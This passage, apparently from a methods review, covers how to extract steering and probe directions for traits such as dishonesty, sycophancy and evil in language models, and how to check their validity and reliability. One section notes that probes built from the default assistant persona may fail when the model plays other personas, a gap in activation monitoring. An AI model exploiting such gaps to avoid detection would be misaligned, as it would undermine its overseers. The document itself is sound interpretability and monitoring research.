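Fitting adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that honest answers get high probabilities and dishonest answers get low ones. The direction is $w$ rescaled to length 1.

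A probe gives the most weight to whatever separates the groups most consistently, even if the difference is small. If every dishonest answer were slightly shorter than its honest counterpart, the probe could separate them largely by length. It may also give weight to a component unrelated to the trait because this cancels noise in another component. *SwordBench* (2026), a comparison of steering methods for image models, therefore includes a variant that estimates the activation pattern associated with the concept instead of interpreting the probe's weights.

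Probes also overfit easily. An activation has several thousand entries, and a training set may contain only a few hundred texts, so many directions will separate the training texts perfectly. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained probes to detect whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint in the prompt. Every probe had an AUROC of 1.00 on its training data, but the probes for individual hints had AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.70 on new questions from GPQA, a difficult science test.

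Where texts have scores and not just labels, researchers can use a regression probe. Ridge regression finds the weights that minimise

$$\sum_i \left(y_i - w \cdot h_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is the trait score for text $i$ and $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large weights. The penalty limits overfitting, but the direction then depends partly on its strength.

Regression probes can also exaggerate the correlations between traits, which matters for discriminant validity. Hsu and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B Instruct each student's answers to one questionnaire and trained probes to predict the student's scores on others. The correlations between predicted scores were stronger than those between real scores, with a slope of 1.96 relating the two.

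When the researchers shuffled the students' scores so that they no longer matched the activations, the average slope was still 0.70. This is presumably because each student's scores stayed together in the shuffle, and probes trained on correlated scores make correlated predictions. Two regression probes may therefore look similar because their training scores were correlated, even if the model represents the traits separately.

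### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis finds the line along which a set of vectors varies most. To use it for a concept direction, researchers write pairs of texts that differ only in the concept and record the activation at the last token of each. They subtract one activation from the other, which gives a difference $\delta_i$ for each pair. The direction is the unit vector $u$ that maximises

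$$\sum_i \left(u \cdot \delta_i\right)^2$$

Because of the square, $u$ and $-u$ fit equally well. Researchers have to use labelled examples to decide which one represents more of the trait, and a wrong choice would turn a cosine of 0.6 into -0.6.

The resulting direction follows the largest source of variation, which may not be the trait. If the paired texts differ more in length than in honesty, the direction may represent length. Standard software also subtracts the average of the vectors before measuring variation. If every $\delta_i$ is "honest minus dishonest", that average is the difference in means, so subtracting it removes the most obvious trace of the trait. Switching to "dishonest minus honest" for a random half of the pairs avoids this.

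Papers also differ in the data to which they apply principal component analysis (PCA). *Steering Awareness* (2025) subtracts a baseline from a concept's activations and applies PCA to the result, without forming pairs. Lu and colleagues applied PCA to their finished directions for characters. At the middle layer of all three models, the first component had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the contrast between the default assistant and the other characters. They still recommended the contrast for other models, because the first component might represent something else in those models.

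Difference in means and principal component analysis can give different directions even on the same prompts. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports cosines between their directions from -0.54 to 0.32.

### Vectors optimised for their effect

Another approach ignores how activations differ between texts. Researchers add a vector $v$ to the residual stream and adjust it by gradient descent, a method of repeated small improvements, until the steered model gives a high probability to chosen target texts:

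$$v = \arg\max_{v} \sum_i \log P\left(\text{target}_i \mid \text{prompt}_i,\; h_\ell + v\right)$$

The model's weights do not change. *SYNC* (2026) describes a version that trains the vector on pairs of responses to make one response in each pair more likely relative to the other. The training also reverses the vector's sign and the preference together, so that subtracting the finished vector suppresses the trait.

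Nguyen and colleagues compared this approach with the difference in means. Their prompts contained a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion. The trait was the model's tendency to acknowledge the cue in its reasoning. They optimised one vector to make the model acknowledge the specific cue in the prompt, and another to make it write a fixed passage in which it decides to consider any hints.

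In all three models, the cosines between the optimised vectors and the differences in means were between -0.04 and 0.04. Random directions in spaces of this size typically have cosines of about 0.02 in absolute value, so the two approaches gave almost unrelated directions. The two optimised vectors were more similar to each other, with cosines of 0.23 to 0.43.

The optimised vectors nevertheless changed behaviour about as much as the differences in means did. In Gemma-3 12B, both raised the rate of acknowledgement by 24 to 28 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. However, the cosines come from vectors built on GPQA, where the difference in means raised the rate by only 6 points. Steering had very little effect in most settings in the smaller models, so similar results there are weak evidence that the two methods work equally well.

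In a space with thousands of dimensions, many vectors can push a model towards the same output, and optimisation does not specifically favour the one along which activations normally differ. A low cosine between an optimised vector and a difference in means is therefore weak evidence that either is mislabelled. If a matrix includes optimised vectors, researchers should report their cosines separately so that they do not lower the other methods' average same-trait agreement.

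### Shared prompts and shared flaws

Extraction methods are easy to add because they can all run on the same saved activations. *Steering Awareness* lists nine: three use averages, three use probes and three use patterns of variation. The six based on probes or variation all used the same 17 prompt templates for each concept. If those templates always express a concept in an excited tone, all six methods can pick up the excitement.

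Herbster and colleagues found that their logistic-regression directions for dishonesty and dismissiveness closely matched the difference in means at every layer. This is evidence that the choice between the two calculations mattered little. But both calculations used answers to the same contrasting instructions, so their agreement does not show that the directions represent those traits.

Changing the texts has a larger effect. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) extracted directions for 36 behaviours from Llama-2-7B-Chat. They put the same questions into seven formats and kept the extraction method and layer fixed. Some formats ended with an answer filled in, some began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and some included five worked examples.

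Directions from different formats had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Directions from different samples of 200 to 500 texts in the same format had cosines above 0.99, so random error cannot explain the disagreement between formats. With only 5 to 30 texts, directions from the same format varied enough to hide the differences between formats. A researcher who leaves reliabilities out of the matrix could therefore mistake the effect of a small sample for a method effect.

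Nguyen and colleagues also compared two differences in means, one computed from reasoning the model had written and the other from fixed templates that either acknowledged or ignored the cue. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B, 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B and -0.01 in Qwen-3.5 9B.

Changing the prompt source is usually a harder test than changing the extraction method, because new texts can remove a confound that a new calculation on the old texts would leave in place. For example, if a sycophancy direction from system-prompted answers resembles one from stories in which the flatterers are terse, a gushing style is a poor explanation for the resemblance. Changing the extraction method can still lower the cosines more, as with the optimised vectors.

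New texts may still carry the confound if the same language model wrote them all. In Lu and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4 helped draw up the list of characters and wrote both the system prompts and the 240 questions that every character answered. Using the same questions for every trait makes sense within a method, because the questions then can't cause differences between directions. It is a weakness in comparisons across methods, because any recurring pattern in the model's writing can affect every direction.

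*PERSONA* (2026), in which Feng and colleagues made the ten personality directions described earlier, tests whether it matters which language model writes the contrasting prompts. The researchers had several models write prompts and used the resulting directions to steer the same Llama model. Steering remained effective even when small open models wrote the prompts. But directions can steer equally well and still point different ways, as in the study by Braun and colleagues, so we can infer little from this result about the cosines between them. Questionnaire items written by psychologists, or fixed templates, would depend less on language models.

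### Layers

Directions from neighbouring layers resemble each other partly because each layer only adds to the residual stream. If $g_\ell$ is what layer $\ell$ adds, averaged over the tokens of an answer, the differences in means before and after that layer are related by

$$v_{\ell+1} = v_\ell + \left(\bar{g}_\ell^{\,+} - \bar{g}_\ell^{\,-}\right)$$

where the bars stand for averages over the answers with and without the trait. The new direction contains the whole of the old one. Unless the layer adds a large difference of its own, the cosine between the two will be close to 1, whether or not the label is right.

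Layers far apart can also produce similar directions. *Steering at the Source* compares persona vectors from every layer of two models. The vectors were highly similar from about layer 14 to the end in Llama-3.1-8B, and from about layer 20 to the end in Qwen2.5-7B. Using three layers from the second half of Llama would therefore be close to using a single method. Persona vectors and activations for general text changed sharply at different layers, so researchers need to look for these transitions in the trait directions themselves.

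Very early layers may not yet separate the traits. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarises research suggesting that early layers often represent grammar and local word meaning, while later ones represent more abstract content. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the directions for agreeing with true claims and agreeing with false claims separated only in later layers. A matrix from layer 5 might therefore fail on discriminant validity even if the model distinguishes the traits at layer 25.

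Researchers often choose the best layer for each direction, which mixes the effect of the layer with that of the trait. Nguyen and colleagues chose layers separately for four cues in Gemma-3 12B. The directions from layers 12, 15 and 41 had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, but the direction from layer 7 had slightly negative cosines with all three. When the researchers used templates and took all four directions from layer 24, the average cosine was 0.88. The change of layer may not fully explain this increase, because the texts changed too.

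Choosing the best layer can also inflate a result. When Hsu and colleagues instead took the layer 60% of the way through each model, their strongest model's match with the students' correlations fell from 0.66 to 0.51. Across all 14 models, the average change was only 0.035. Researchers should use the same layers for every trait in a matrix and choose them before seeing the cosines.

### Evil directions from descriptions, dialogues and stories

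In a May 2026 study of persona vectors during pretraining, Moskvoretskii and colleagues changed the kind of text more drastically than Braun and colleagues did. The steering results described earlier came from having a model continue a description, a dialogue or a narration about an evil character. The description introduces Alex as someone who intends harm and then gives a situation to complete. The dialogue shows a few sample conversations and stops just before Alex's next turn. The narration gives some example stories and asks for a new one about a neutral situation.

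In each of two open models, OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, the evil directions from the three kinds of text had cosines below 0.5 with one another. The researchers also replaced GPT-4.1-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge of which answers were evil and coherent enough to use. In OLMo-3-7B, the old and new directions from the same kind of text had cosines of 0.99 for descriptions, 0.93 for dialogues and 0.98 for narration.

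Some changes of method test little. Replacing the judge, for example, changes which answers survive the filter but not the prompts that produced them. If those prompts made every evil answer theatrical, the old and new judges would probably both have passed theatrical answers.

The low cosines between kinds of text could be a method effect, since a direction from stories may contain features of storytelling. They could also reflect differences between the language models that helped write the prompts: Gemini 2.5 Pro for the descriptions, GPT-5.1 for the dialogues and an uncensored version of Llama-3-8B for the stories. Using a different model for each kind of text makes the methods more independent, but it also makes these two explanations hard to tell apart.

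Another possibility is that the texts bring out different forms of evil. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted steered answers by motive, using four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister. Harm as a means to an end was the most common motive for every direction in OLMo-3-7B. The description direction more often produced attacks provoked by wounded pride. The dialogue direction more often produced harm justified by ideals, and rarely produced sadism. If the texts do bring out different forms, "evil" may be too broad to have a single direction.

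Random error may also have contributed to the disagreement. About 72% of the description pairs passed the judge's filter, compared with 28% for narration and 14% for dialogue. The study's standard procedure used 100 answers per persona, so if the dialogue set was of similar size, only about 14 pairs would have remained. Braun and colleagues found that directions extracted from so few texts are unstable. Repeating each extraction with new prompts would show how much of the disagreement is due to random error.

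A cosine of 0.45 is far above what random directions would give, so the three evil directions share something. But even without these complications, it would not show whether the label is right, because Campbell and Fiske's comparison also needs a different-trait value, such as the cosine between the description directions for evil and impoliteness.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues varied the kind of text only for evil, because writing the extra prompts took considerable work and evil was the easiest trait to steer. They replaced the judge for all four traits and found cosines of at least 0.93 between directions for the same trait, but those directions all came from descriptions.

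### The persona a model is playing

Prompt sources can differ in who displays the trait as well as in the form of the text. The assistant displays it in system-prompted answers, while a character displays it in a story. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, suggests that this matters. It reports that the directions extracted for traits such as assertiveness varied substantially with the persona the model was prompted to play.

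The differences followed a consistent pattern across traits and personas, and they corresponded to differences in how well probes worked and how steering changed the model's behaviour. The authors conclude that directions from the default assistant may work less well when the model behaves least like that assistant, which is when monitoring is most needed.

In a multitrait-multimethod matrix, a low cosine between directions from system prompts and from stories may come from the change of persona. Researchers can keep the persona constant by using the same character in the answers, dialogues and stories, or they can vary it as a fourth part of the method if they want to know whether a direction still works when the model plays someone else.

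### Counting a full design

In a crossed design, researchers extract a direction for every combination of trait, extraction method, prompt source and layer. Suppose they study six traits using three extraction methods (difference in means, logistic regression and principal component analysis), three prompt sources (system-prompted answers, stories and questionnaire items) and three layers (early, middle and late). Each combination of extraction method, prompt source and layer counts as one method, so the design has $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ methods and $6 \times 27 = 162$ directions, which form $162 \times 161 / 2 = 13{,}041$ pairs.

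| Kind of pair | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Different traits, same method | 27 × 15 | 405 |
| Same trait, methods differing in one part | 6 × 81 | 486 |
| Same trait, methods differing in two parts | 6 × 162 | 972 |
| Same trait, methods sharing no part | 6 × 108 | 648 |
| Different traits, different methods | 15 × 702 | 10,530 |
| All pairs | | 13,041 |

The strictest comparison is between the 648 same-trait pairs that share no part of the method and the 405 different-trait pairs that share all of it. If two of the six traits are near-synonyms, 27 of the 405 pairs are between those two traits, which leaves 378 for testing discriminant validity.

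The 486 same-trait pairs whose methods differ in only one part consist of 162 that differ in extraction method, 162 in prompt source and 162 in layer. Comparing the average agreement in each group would show which change lowers agreement most in the model under study.

There is less independent evidence than these numbers suggest. Six traits and three prompt sources require only 18 sets of texts, and each set produces nine directions. The 648 pairs that share no part of the method come from only 18 comparisons between sets of texts, three for each trait, and each comparison covers 36 combinations of extraction method and layer, so a flaw in one set of stories would affect many of the values.

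Most of the work in this design is preparing the texts, since researchers can record every layer in one run and apply all three extraction methods to the saved activations. To estimate reliability, they would need a second, independent sample for each of the 18 sets. If the full design is too much work, they should keep all the prompt sources and use fewer extraction methods or layers. Six traits and three sources, with one extraction method at one layer, still give 18 same-trait pairs from different sources and 45 different-trait pairs from the same source.

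## Measuring agreement between two directions

Psychologists fill a multitrait-multimethod matrix with correlations between people's scores. For concept directions, researchers can use either correlations between the directions' scores on a set of texts or cosine similarities between the directions themselves, and the two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of directions.

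### Cosine similarity and score correlation

The cosine similarity of two directions $v$ and $w$ depends only on the angle between them:

$$\cos(v, w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert}$$

For a score correlation, researchers project the activation of each text onto both directions and correlate the two lists of scores. The result depends on how the activations vary from text to text. Let $\Sigma$ be their covariance matrix, a table with the variance of each coordinate on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates elsewhere. Then

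$$r(v, w) = \frac{v^\top \Sigma\, w}{\sqrt{(v^\top \Sigma\, v)(w^\top \Sigma\, w)}}$$

The formulas differ only in $\Sigma$. If activations vary equally in all directions, $\Sigma$ is a constant times the identity matrix. The constant cancels, so both formulas give the same result.

In every other case, the cosine and the correlation between scores disagree about some pairs of directions. For example, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. An activation $(x, y)$ has the scores $x + y$ and $x - y$, whose covariance is the variance of $x$ minus the variance of $y$. The scores are therefore uncorrelated only if $x$ and $y$ have equal variance. The same argument applies to any two perpendicular axes in a larger space.

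Real activations vary much more along some coordinates than others. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* that a single coordinate accounted for 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B, and a single coordinate accounted for 32% in Llama-3.1-8B.

### A worked example

Suppose activations have only two coordinates. Among texts of the same class, the first coordinate has a variance of 9, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. On average, sycophantic texts differ from other texts by $(3, 1)$, and malicious texts by $(3, -1)$.

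These averages are the difference-in-means directions. Their cosine is $(9 - 1)/10 = 0.80$, and their score correlation is $(9 \times 9 - 1)/(9 \times 9 + 1) = 80/82$, or about 0.98.

Another researcher uses linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that separates two classes most widely relative to the spread within them. To do this, it multiplies the difference in means by the inverse of the covariance matrix:

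$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\left(\mu^+ - \mu^-\right)$$

Here that means dividing the first coordinate by 9, which gives $(1/3, 1)$ for sycophancy and $(1/3, -1)$ for malice. These directions have a cosine of -0.80, and their scores have a correlation of 0.

| Directions | Cosine similarity | Score correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Linear discriminant | -0.80 | 0 |

If same-trait cross-method agreement were 0.6 on both score correlation and cosine similarity, the difference-in-means directions would fail Campbell and Fiske's comparison on both measures. The discriminant directions would pass on score correlation. They would also pass on cosine similarity if the researcher kept the minus sign, but would fail if the researcher compared absolute values.

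All four numbers are correct. The traits have the same effect on the first coordinate and opposite effects on the second. The first coordinate varies so much that it dominates the difference-in-means scores, while the discriminant directions give it less weight. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), which concerns tests for bias in word embeddings, describes a similar distortion in which high-variance directions dominate a cosine and can hide differences in other directions.

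As a correction, it proposes whitening, which rescales the space so that activations vary equally in all directions. In the example, whitening divides the first coordinate by 3, so the mean differences become $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Their cosine is 0, the same as the score correlation of the discriminant directions. However, whitening requires estimating the whole covariance matrix, and a few hundred texts are not enough to estimate one with thousands of rows. Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation is easier but doesn't remove the correlations between coordinates.

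The better measure depends on how the directions will be used. Steering adds the vector itself to an activation, so cosine similarity shows how alike two interventions are, though not whether they change behaviour in the same way. Monitoring uses only the projections, so score correlation is more relevant. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) also treats the two kinds of agreement separately, because systems with similar directions can apply different thresholds to them. Researchers can report both measures if they choose, before seeing the results, which one will determine their conclusion.

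### Choosing texts for the scores

Unlike a cosine, the score correlation between two directions depends on which texts are scored. Suppose half the texts in the example show both sycophancy and malice and the other half show neither. If the effects of the two traits add up, the halves differ by $(6, 0)$, which raises the variance of the first coordinate from 9 to 18. The score correlation of the discriminant directions then rises from 0 to 0.33. If half the texts are only sycophantic and the other half only malicious, it falls to -0.33 instead.

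The traits should therefore vary independently in the texts used for scoring. Otherwise, a high correlation may show only that the researcher chose texts in which flatterers are also cruel.

Those texts should also be ones that were not used to build the directions. An activation used to build a direction is part of that direction, so its projection is too high. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* points out that reusing texts would inflate scores even for random activations, because unrelated activations are almost perpendicular in a high-dimensional space, while every activation lines up perfectly with itself. Before scoring a text on its own concept, the study rebuilds the direction without that text.

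### Reliability from split halves

Any direction extracted from a limited number of texts contains random error. To measure its reliability, researchers can divide the texts into two halves, extract a direction from each, and calculate the cosine between them. The cosine can vary with how the texts are divided, so they usually average over many splits.

Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, did this for sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba. Native speakers wrote 100 pairs of messages in each language, four pairs on each of 25 topics, with one message expressing pleasure and the other annoyance. The researchers extracted difference-in-means directions from the last token of each message in three of Google's Gemma 4 models and in AfroLlama, a model for African languages.

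They used ten topics to choose a layer and the other fifteen to measure reliability. They kept all four pairs on a topic in the same half, because two halves that share a topic can agree for reasons unrelated to sentiment. The table gives the range over the four models, along with the accuracy of a linear probe at the same layer.

| Language | Split-half agreement | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
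| English | 0.737 to 0.870 | 0.967 to 1.000 |
| Hausa | 0.589 to 0.762 | 0.767 to 0.867 |
| Yoruba | 0.101 to 0.399 | 0.625 to 0.742 |

Even in Yoruba, the probes were right more often than the 50% expected by chance. In one Gemma model, the probe was right 62.5% of the time, although the directions from the two halves had a cosine of only 0.101. Good classification therefore does not show that a direction is reliable. It is unclear from the study why the results were worst for Yoruba. One possible reason is that the models split Yoruba words into more tokens, but they have probably also seen less Yoruba text.

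A reliable direction can still have the wrong label. When Said and colleagues averaged activations over all the tokens of Yoruba messages in AfroLlama, split-half agreement at layer 2 was 0.943 on the topics used for choosing a layer, but the direction was nearly identical to one for sentence length (cosine 0.997). They therefore excluded layers where the cosine with the length direction was 0.15 or higher.

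Estimating a direction from more texts reduces its random error. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) used language models to write stories for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as warmth and coldness. With eight stories for each side, directions from independent samples had median cosines of 0.39 to 0.47 in three models. With 128 stories, the median cosines were 0.91 to 0.93. Directions from only eight stories for each side still classified new stories well, with median AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.93.

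The number of texts needed for a direction to stabilise also depends on the trait. Directions for truthfulness versus lying and loyalty versus betrayal were among the slowest 5% to stabilise in every model. Scherbakov and colleagues found that directions stabilised more slowly when the stories for the two sides used similar words. A matrix therefore needs a separate reliability for each trait and method, because traits can differ in reliability even when they have the same number of prompts.

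Some published figures that look like reliabilities are too high because the samples they compare overlap. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares directions from small samples with a direction from 500 pairs of activations, using 36 datasets of behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. For most datasets, the cosine was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. But the small samples came from the same 500 pairs, so the directions being compared share some random error. If the error for each pair is independent, a dataset with a cosine of 0.9 at 100 pairs would have a cosine of only about 0.76 between directions from two separate samples of 100.

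### From half the texts to all of them

Each half contains only half the texts, so split-half agreement understates the reliability of a direction from the full sample. The Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict the reliability of a longer test, corrects for this. If $r$ is the agreement between halves, the reliability of the full-sample direction is

$$\rho = \frac{2r}{1 + r}$$

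The formula follows from a simple model of the error. Suppose that an extracted direction is the true direction plus noise, and that the noise is perpendicular to the true direction and unrelated between samples. Let the true direction have squared length $s^2$ and the noise in the full sample have squared length $N$. Halving the sample doubles the noise's squared length, so the cosine between the directions from the two halves is $r = s^2/(s^2 + 2N)$. Directions from two full-sized samples would have a cosine of $s^2/(s^2 + N)$, which equals $2r/(1+r)$.

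For a sample $k$ times as large, the same reasoning gives

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k - 1)\,r}$$

Data from Scherbakov and colleagues provide a test of this model. When the sample grows 16-fold, from eight stories to 128, the formula predicts that cosines of 0.39 and 0.47 will rise to 0.91 and 0.93, which match the observed range. In a separate comparison, it also predicts the increase from 0.988–0.990 with 250 stories per side to 0.994–0.995 with 500.

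The two comparisons are inconsistent, because the formula predicts only about 0.98 at 500 stories when applied to the values at 128. This is probably because the larger samples kept stories written from the same premise together, so features of the premise cancelled in the subtraction. A reliability therefore applies only to one way of drawing texts, and researchers should split their texts the same way they collected them.

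### Correcting for attenuation

Attenuation is the lowering of a correlation or cosine by random error. In the same noise model, a direction with reliability $\rho$ has a cosine of $\sqrt{\rho}$ with the true direction. Researchers can therefore estimate the cosine between two true directions by dividing the observed cosine by the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

$$\cos(v, w) \approx \frac{\cos(\hat v, \hat w)}{\sqrt{\rho_v\, \rho_w}}$$

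The hats mark the extracted directions. In one Gemma model, Said and colleagues found a cosine of 0.464 between the sentiment direction from native Hausa messages and the one from English messages that people had translated into Hausa. The split-half agreements were 0.703 and 0.332, which the Spearman-Brown formula converts to reliabilities of 0.826 and 0.499. The corrected cosine is $0.464/\sqrt{0.826 \times 0.499}$, or about 0.72.

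Before correction, the two kinds of text seem to give rather different directions. After correction, much of the difference looks like random error. But the 95% interval for the observed cosine runs from -0.04 to 0.97, and the correction does not narrow it.

The correction also assumes that the errors in the two directions are unrelated. Said and colleagues tested Hausa messages that software had translated into English and back. In the same model, the directions from the original and retranslated messages had a cosine of 0.889. Dividing by the square root of the reliabilities gives 1.09, which is impossible for a cosine. The retranslated messages kept the accidental features of the originals, so the two directions shared much of their error. All 15 comparisons of this kind in Hausa and Yoruba exceeded 1 after correction.

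Shared error is a particular problem when comparing directions for different traits found by the same method. If a researcher subtracts the same set of neutral answers from both sycophantic and malicious answers, any chance feature of the neutral answers enters both directions and makes them more alike, so the traits seem harder to tell apart than they are.

Scherbakov and colleagues avoided this by comparing one trait's direction from the first half of the stories with the other trait's direction from the second half. Some directions were still very close, such as warmth versus coldness and empathy versus indifference in Qwen3-8B, which had a cosine of 0.943. But every concept's distance to its nearest neighbour was at least 2.4 times the estimated random error, which shows that no two directions were copies of each other. Discriminant validity is a stricter test, since it would require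 same-trait agreement across methods to exceed 0.943.

The correction matters most when extraction methods differ in reliability. Said and colleagues compared differences in means with the weights of logistic-regression probes and found the differences in means more stable in all 23 combinations of model, language and way of reading activations. For English in one Gemma model, split-half agreement was 0.858 for the difference in means and 0.516 for the probe. Even if both methods estimated the same direction, their cosine in independent samples would be only about 0.79. The researchers chose layers where differences in means were stable, which may have put the probes at a disadvantage.

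With enough texts, random error no longer explains why two directions disagree. Scherbakov and colleagues had two language models write stories from the same plan. Directions computed from one model's stories had median cosines of about 0.87 with directions from the other's. Each set contained hundreds of stories per side, so correcting for random error would raise this figure by less than 0.01, and the remaining gap from 1 is a method effect.

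The study also shows that random error and method effects are separate problems. It presented the same stories in several formats, such as a user's message or the assistant's answer. The concepts whose directions changed most with the format were not the ones that needed the most stories. Directions for concepts about presentation, such as verbosity versus terseness, changed most, while the direction for physical violence versus safety changed least.

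### Baselines from random directions

Researchers often judge a cosine by comparing it with cosines between random vectors. For vectors equally likely to point in any direction in a space with $d$ dimensions, the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. If we rotate the space so that one vector lies along the first axis and scale the other to length 1, the cosine is the other vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages $1/d$.

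Llama-2-7B-Chat has 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.016. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) treats a cosine as significant if it is more than three standard deviations from 0, which for this model means an absolute value above 0.047. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) requires only two standard deviations.

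A baseline that treats all directions as equally likely is too easy to beat, because activations are more likely to point in some directions than others. In one model from the cross-modal study, the activations of two random pieces of text had an average cosine of 0.75. Even a random text activation and a random image activation averaged 0.65. Directions computed from activations can retain some of this structure whatever their labels.

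A stronger baseline draws random directions with the same covariance as the activations. The typical size of a cosine between two such directions is then about $1/\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions the activations effectively use:

$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal components. If all $d$ variances are equal, $D = d$. If one component accounts for nearly all the variance, $D$ is close to 1, and almost any two random directions are nearly parallel or nearly opposite.

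Reblitz-Richardson calculated this baseline for three models. The second column gives the 95th percentile of cosines between random directions, and the last two give the participation ratio before and after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation.

| Model | 95th percentile | Participation ratio, raw | Participation ratio, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.995 | 1.0 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 1.5 | 89 |
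| OLMo-3-7B | 0.26 | 43 | 94 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the directions for ethics and moral judgement had a cosine of 0.90. That is more than 50 times the standard deviation of the cosine between uniformly random directions, but random directions with the right covariance often have a higher cosine, so the result is not evidence that the model treats the two concepts alike. Rescaling the coordinates makes comparison possible again, although random directions would still typically have cosines of about 0.10 to 0.16 in these models.

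Other baselines preserve other features of the data. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) also shuffles the values of each coordinate separately, which keeps each coordinate's distribution but removes the covariances. This can show whether a result comes from the covariances or from unusual values in single coordinates.

*SteerCheck* (2026) repeats the extraction itself with scrambled labels. For paired texts with activation differences $\delta_i$, it calculates

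$$v_{\text{random}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_i\, \delta_i$$

where each $\epsilon_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. The texts and the calculation stay the same, and only the consistent link to the trait is lost. It is not lost completely in small samples. With 20 pairs, the signs typically have an average of about 0.22 in size, so that fraction of the original difference in means remains.

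The same overlap can look large or small depending on the baseline. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.698 between the six main directions of models from different families. Shuffling the words gives a baseline of 0.025. Keeping the size of each word's displacement and randomising only its direction gives a baseline of 0.636, which is about 0.06 below the reported overlap.

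The different-trait values in a multitrait-multimethod matrix are a demanding baseline because they come from the same activations and the same calculations. A covariance-matched baseline is still worth calculating first. If it is near 1, same-trait and different-trait cosines will both tend to be near 1, and the difference between them will mean little until the researcher rescales the coordinates.

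### Comparing directions from different layers

A few large coordinates can also distort comparisons between directions from different layers. If the same coordinate is very large at layers 10 and 25, it can dominate both directions and give them a high cosine even when their labels differ. This adds to the similarity between neighbouring layers that comes from each layer passing the residual stream to the next.

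*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) shows how unstable such cosines can be. It compares safety directions in a base model with those in a model derived from it. For one pair of models, the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which part of the data the researchers used. Instead of interpreting these values, they divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations and then compared the directions.

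When researchers rescale directions from two layers before comparing them, they need to use the same standard deviations for both. Rescaling each layer by its own standard deviations stretches the two spaces differently, so the angle between a vector in one and a vector in the other no longer has a clear meaning. The same problem arises with probes trained on rescaled activations. Dividing each probe weight by the standard deviation of its coordinate converts the probe to one for raw activations, so researchers can compare it with other raw directions.

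A low cosine between directions from different layers can also be misleading. A network may represent sycophancy along one direction at layer 10 and along a perpendicular one at layer 25, even if both track the trait perfectly. Score correlation avoids this problem because it compares only the scores each text receives at the two layers. One can also look for a rotation that aligns the two spaces, as one comparison of emotion vectors does.

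Researchers can also compare the pattern of relations between traits, which does not require the models to share coordinates. For each concept, Scherbakov and colleagues computed its cosines with the other 1,035 concepts in one model and correlated them with the corresponding cosines in another model. The median rank correlation was 0.987. The comparison resembles Campbell and Fiske's requirement that traits show the same pattern of relations whichever method is used. But all the models processed the same stories, so a bias in the stories would appear in every model and raise the agreement.

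### What centring changes

Centring means subtracting an average, and its effect depends on which average a researcher subtracts.

Subtracting the average activation removes the large component that all texts share, which is behind the cosine of 0.75 between random texts. This changes a direction computed as the average activation for a concept. It doesn't change a direction computed as a difference in means, because the shared component already cancels when one group's mean is subtracted from the other's.

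Score correlation already includes centring, because it is the cosine between two lists of scores after each list's average is subtracted. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested how well different measures matched artificial neurons to the concepts they represent. Adding 1 to every activation cut the accuracy score for cosine, which doesn't subtract the average, from 99.07% to 0.93% and left the score for correlation unchanged.

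A correlation can still mislead if researchers calculate it across traits instead of texts. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) scored 5,001 Reddit posts on 26 psychological traits, once with word lists and once with a language model. The two methods' scores for the same trait had an average correlation of only 0.06 across posts, but their scores for the same post had an average correlation of 0.71 across traits.

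Harry and colleagues conclude that the methods capture the same traits with different calibrations. But a correlation ignores differences of scale and average, so different calibrations alone would not produce a value as low as 0.06. The 0.71 may instead reflect the questionnaires' scales. Its formula uses the scores before standardisation, and some questionnaires ran from 1 to 5 while others ran from -1 to 7, so both methods could give higher numbers on the same scales for every post. Correlating the profiles of two unrelated posts would show how much of the 0.71 comes from this.

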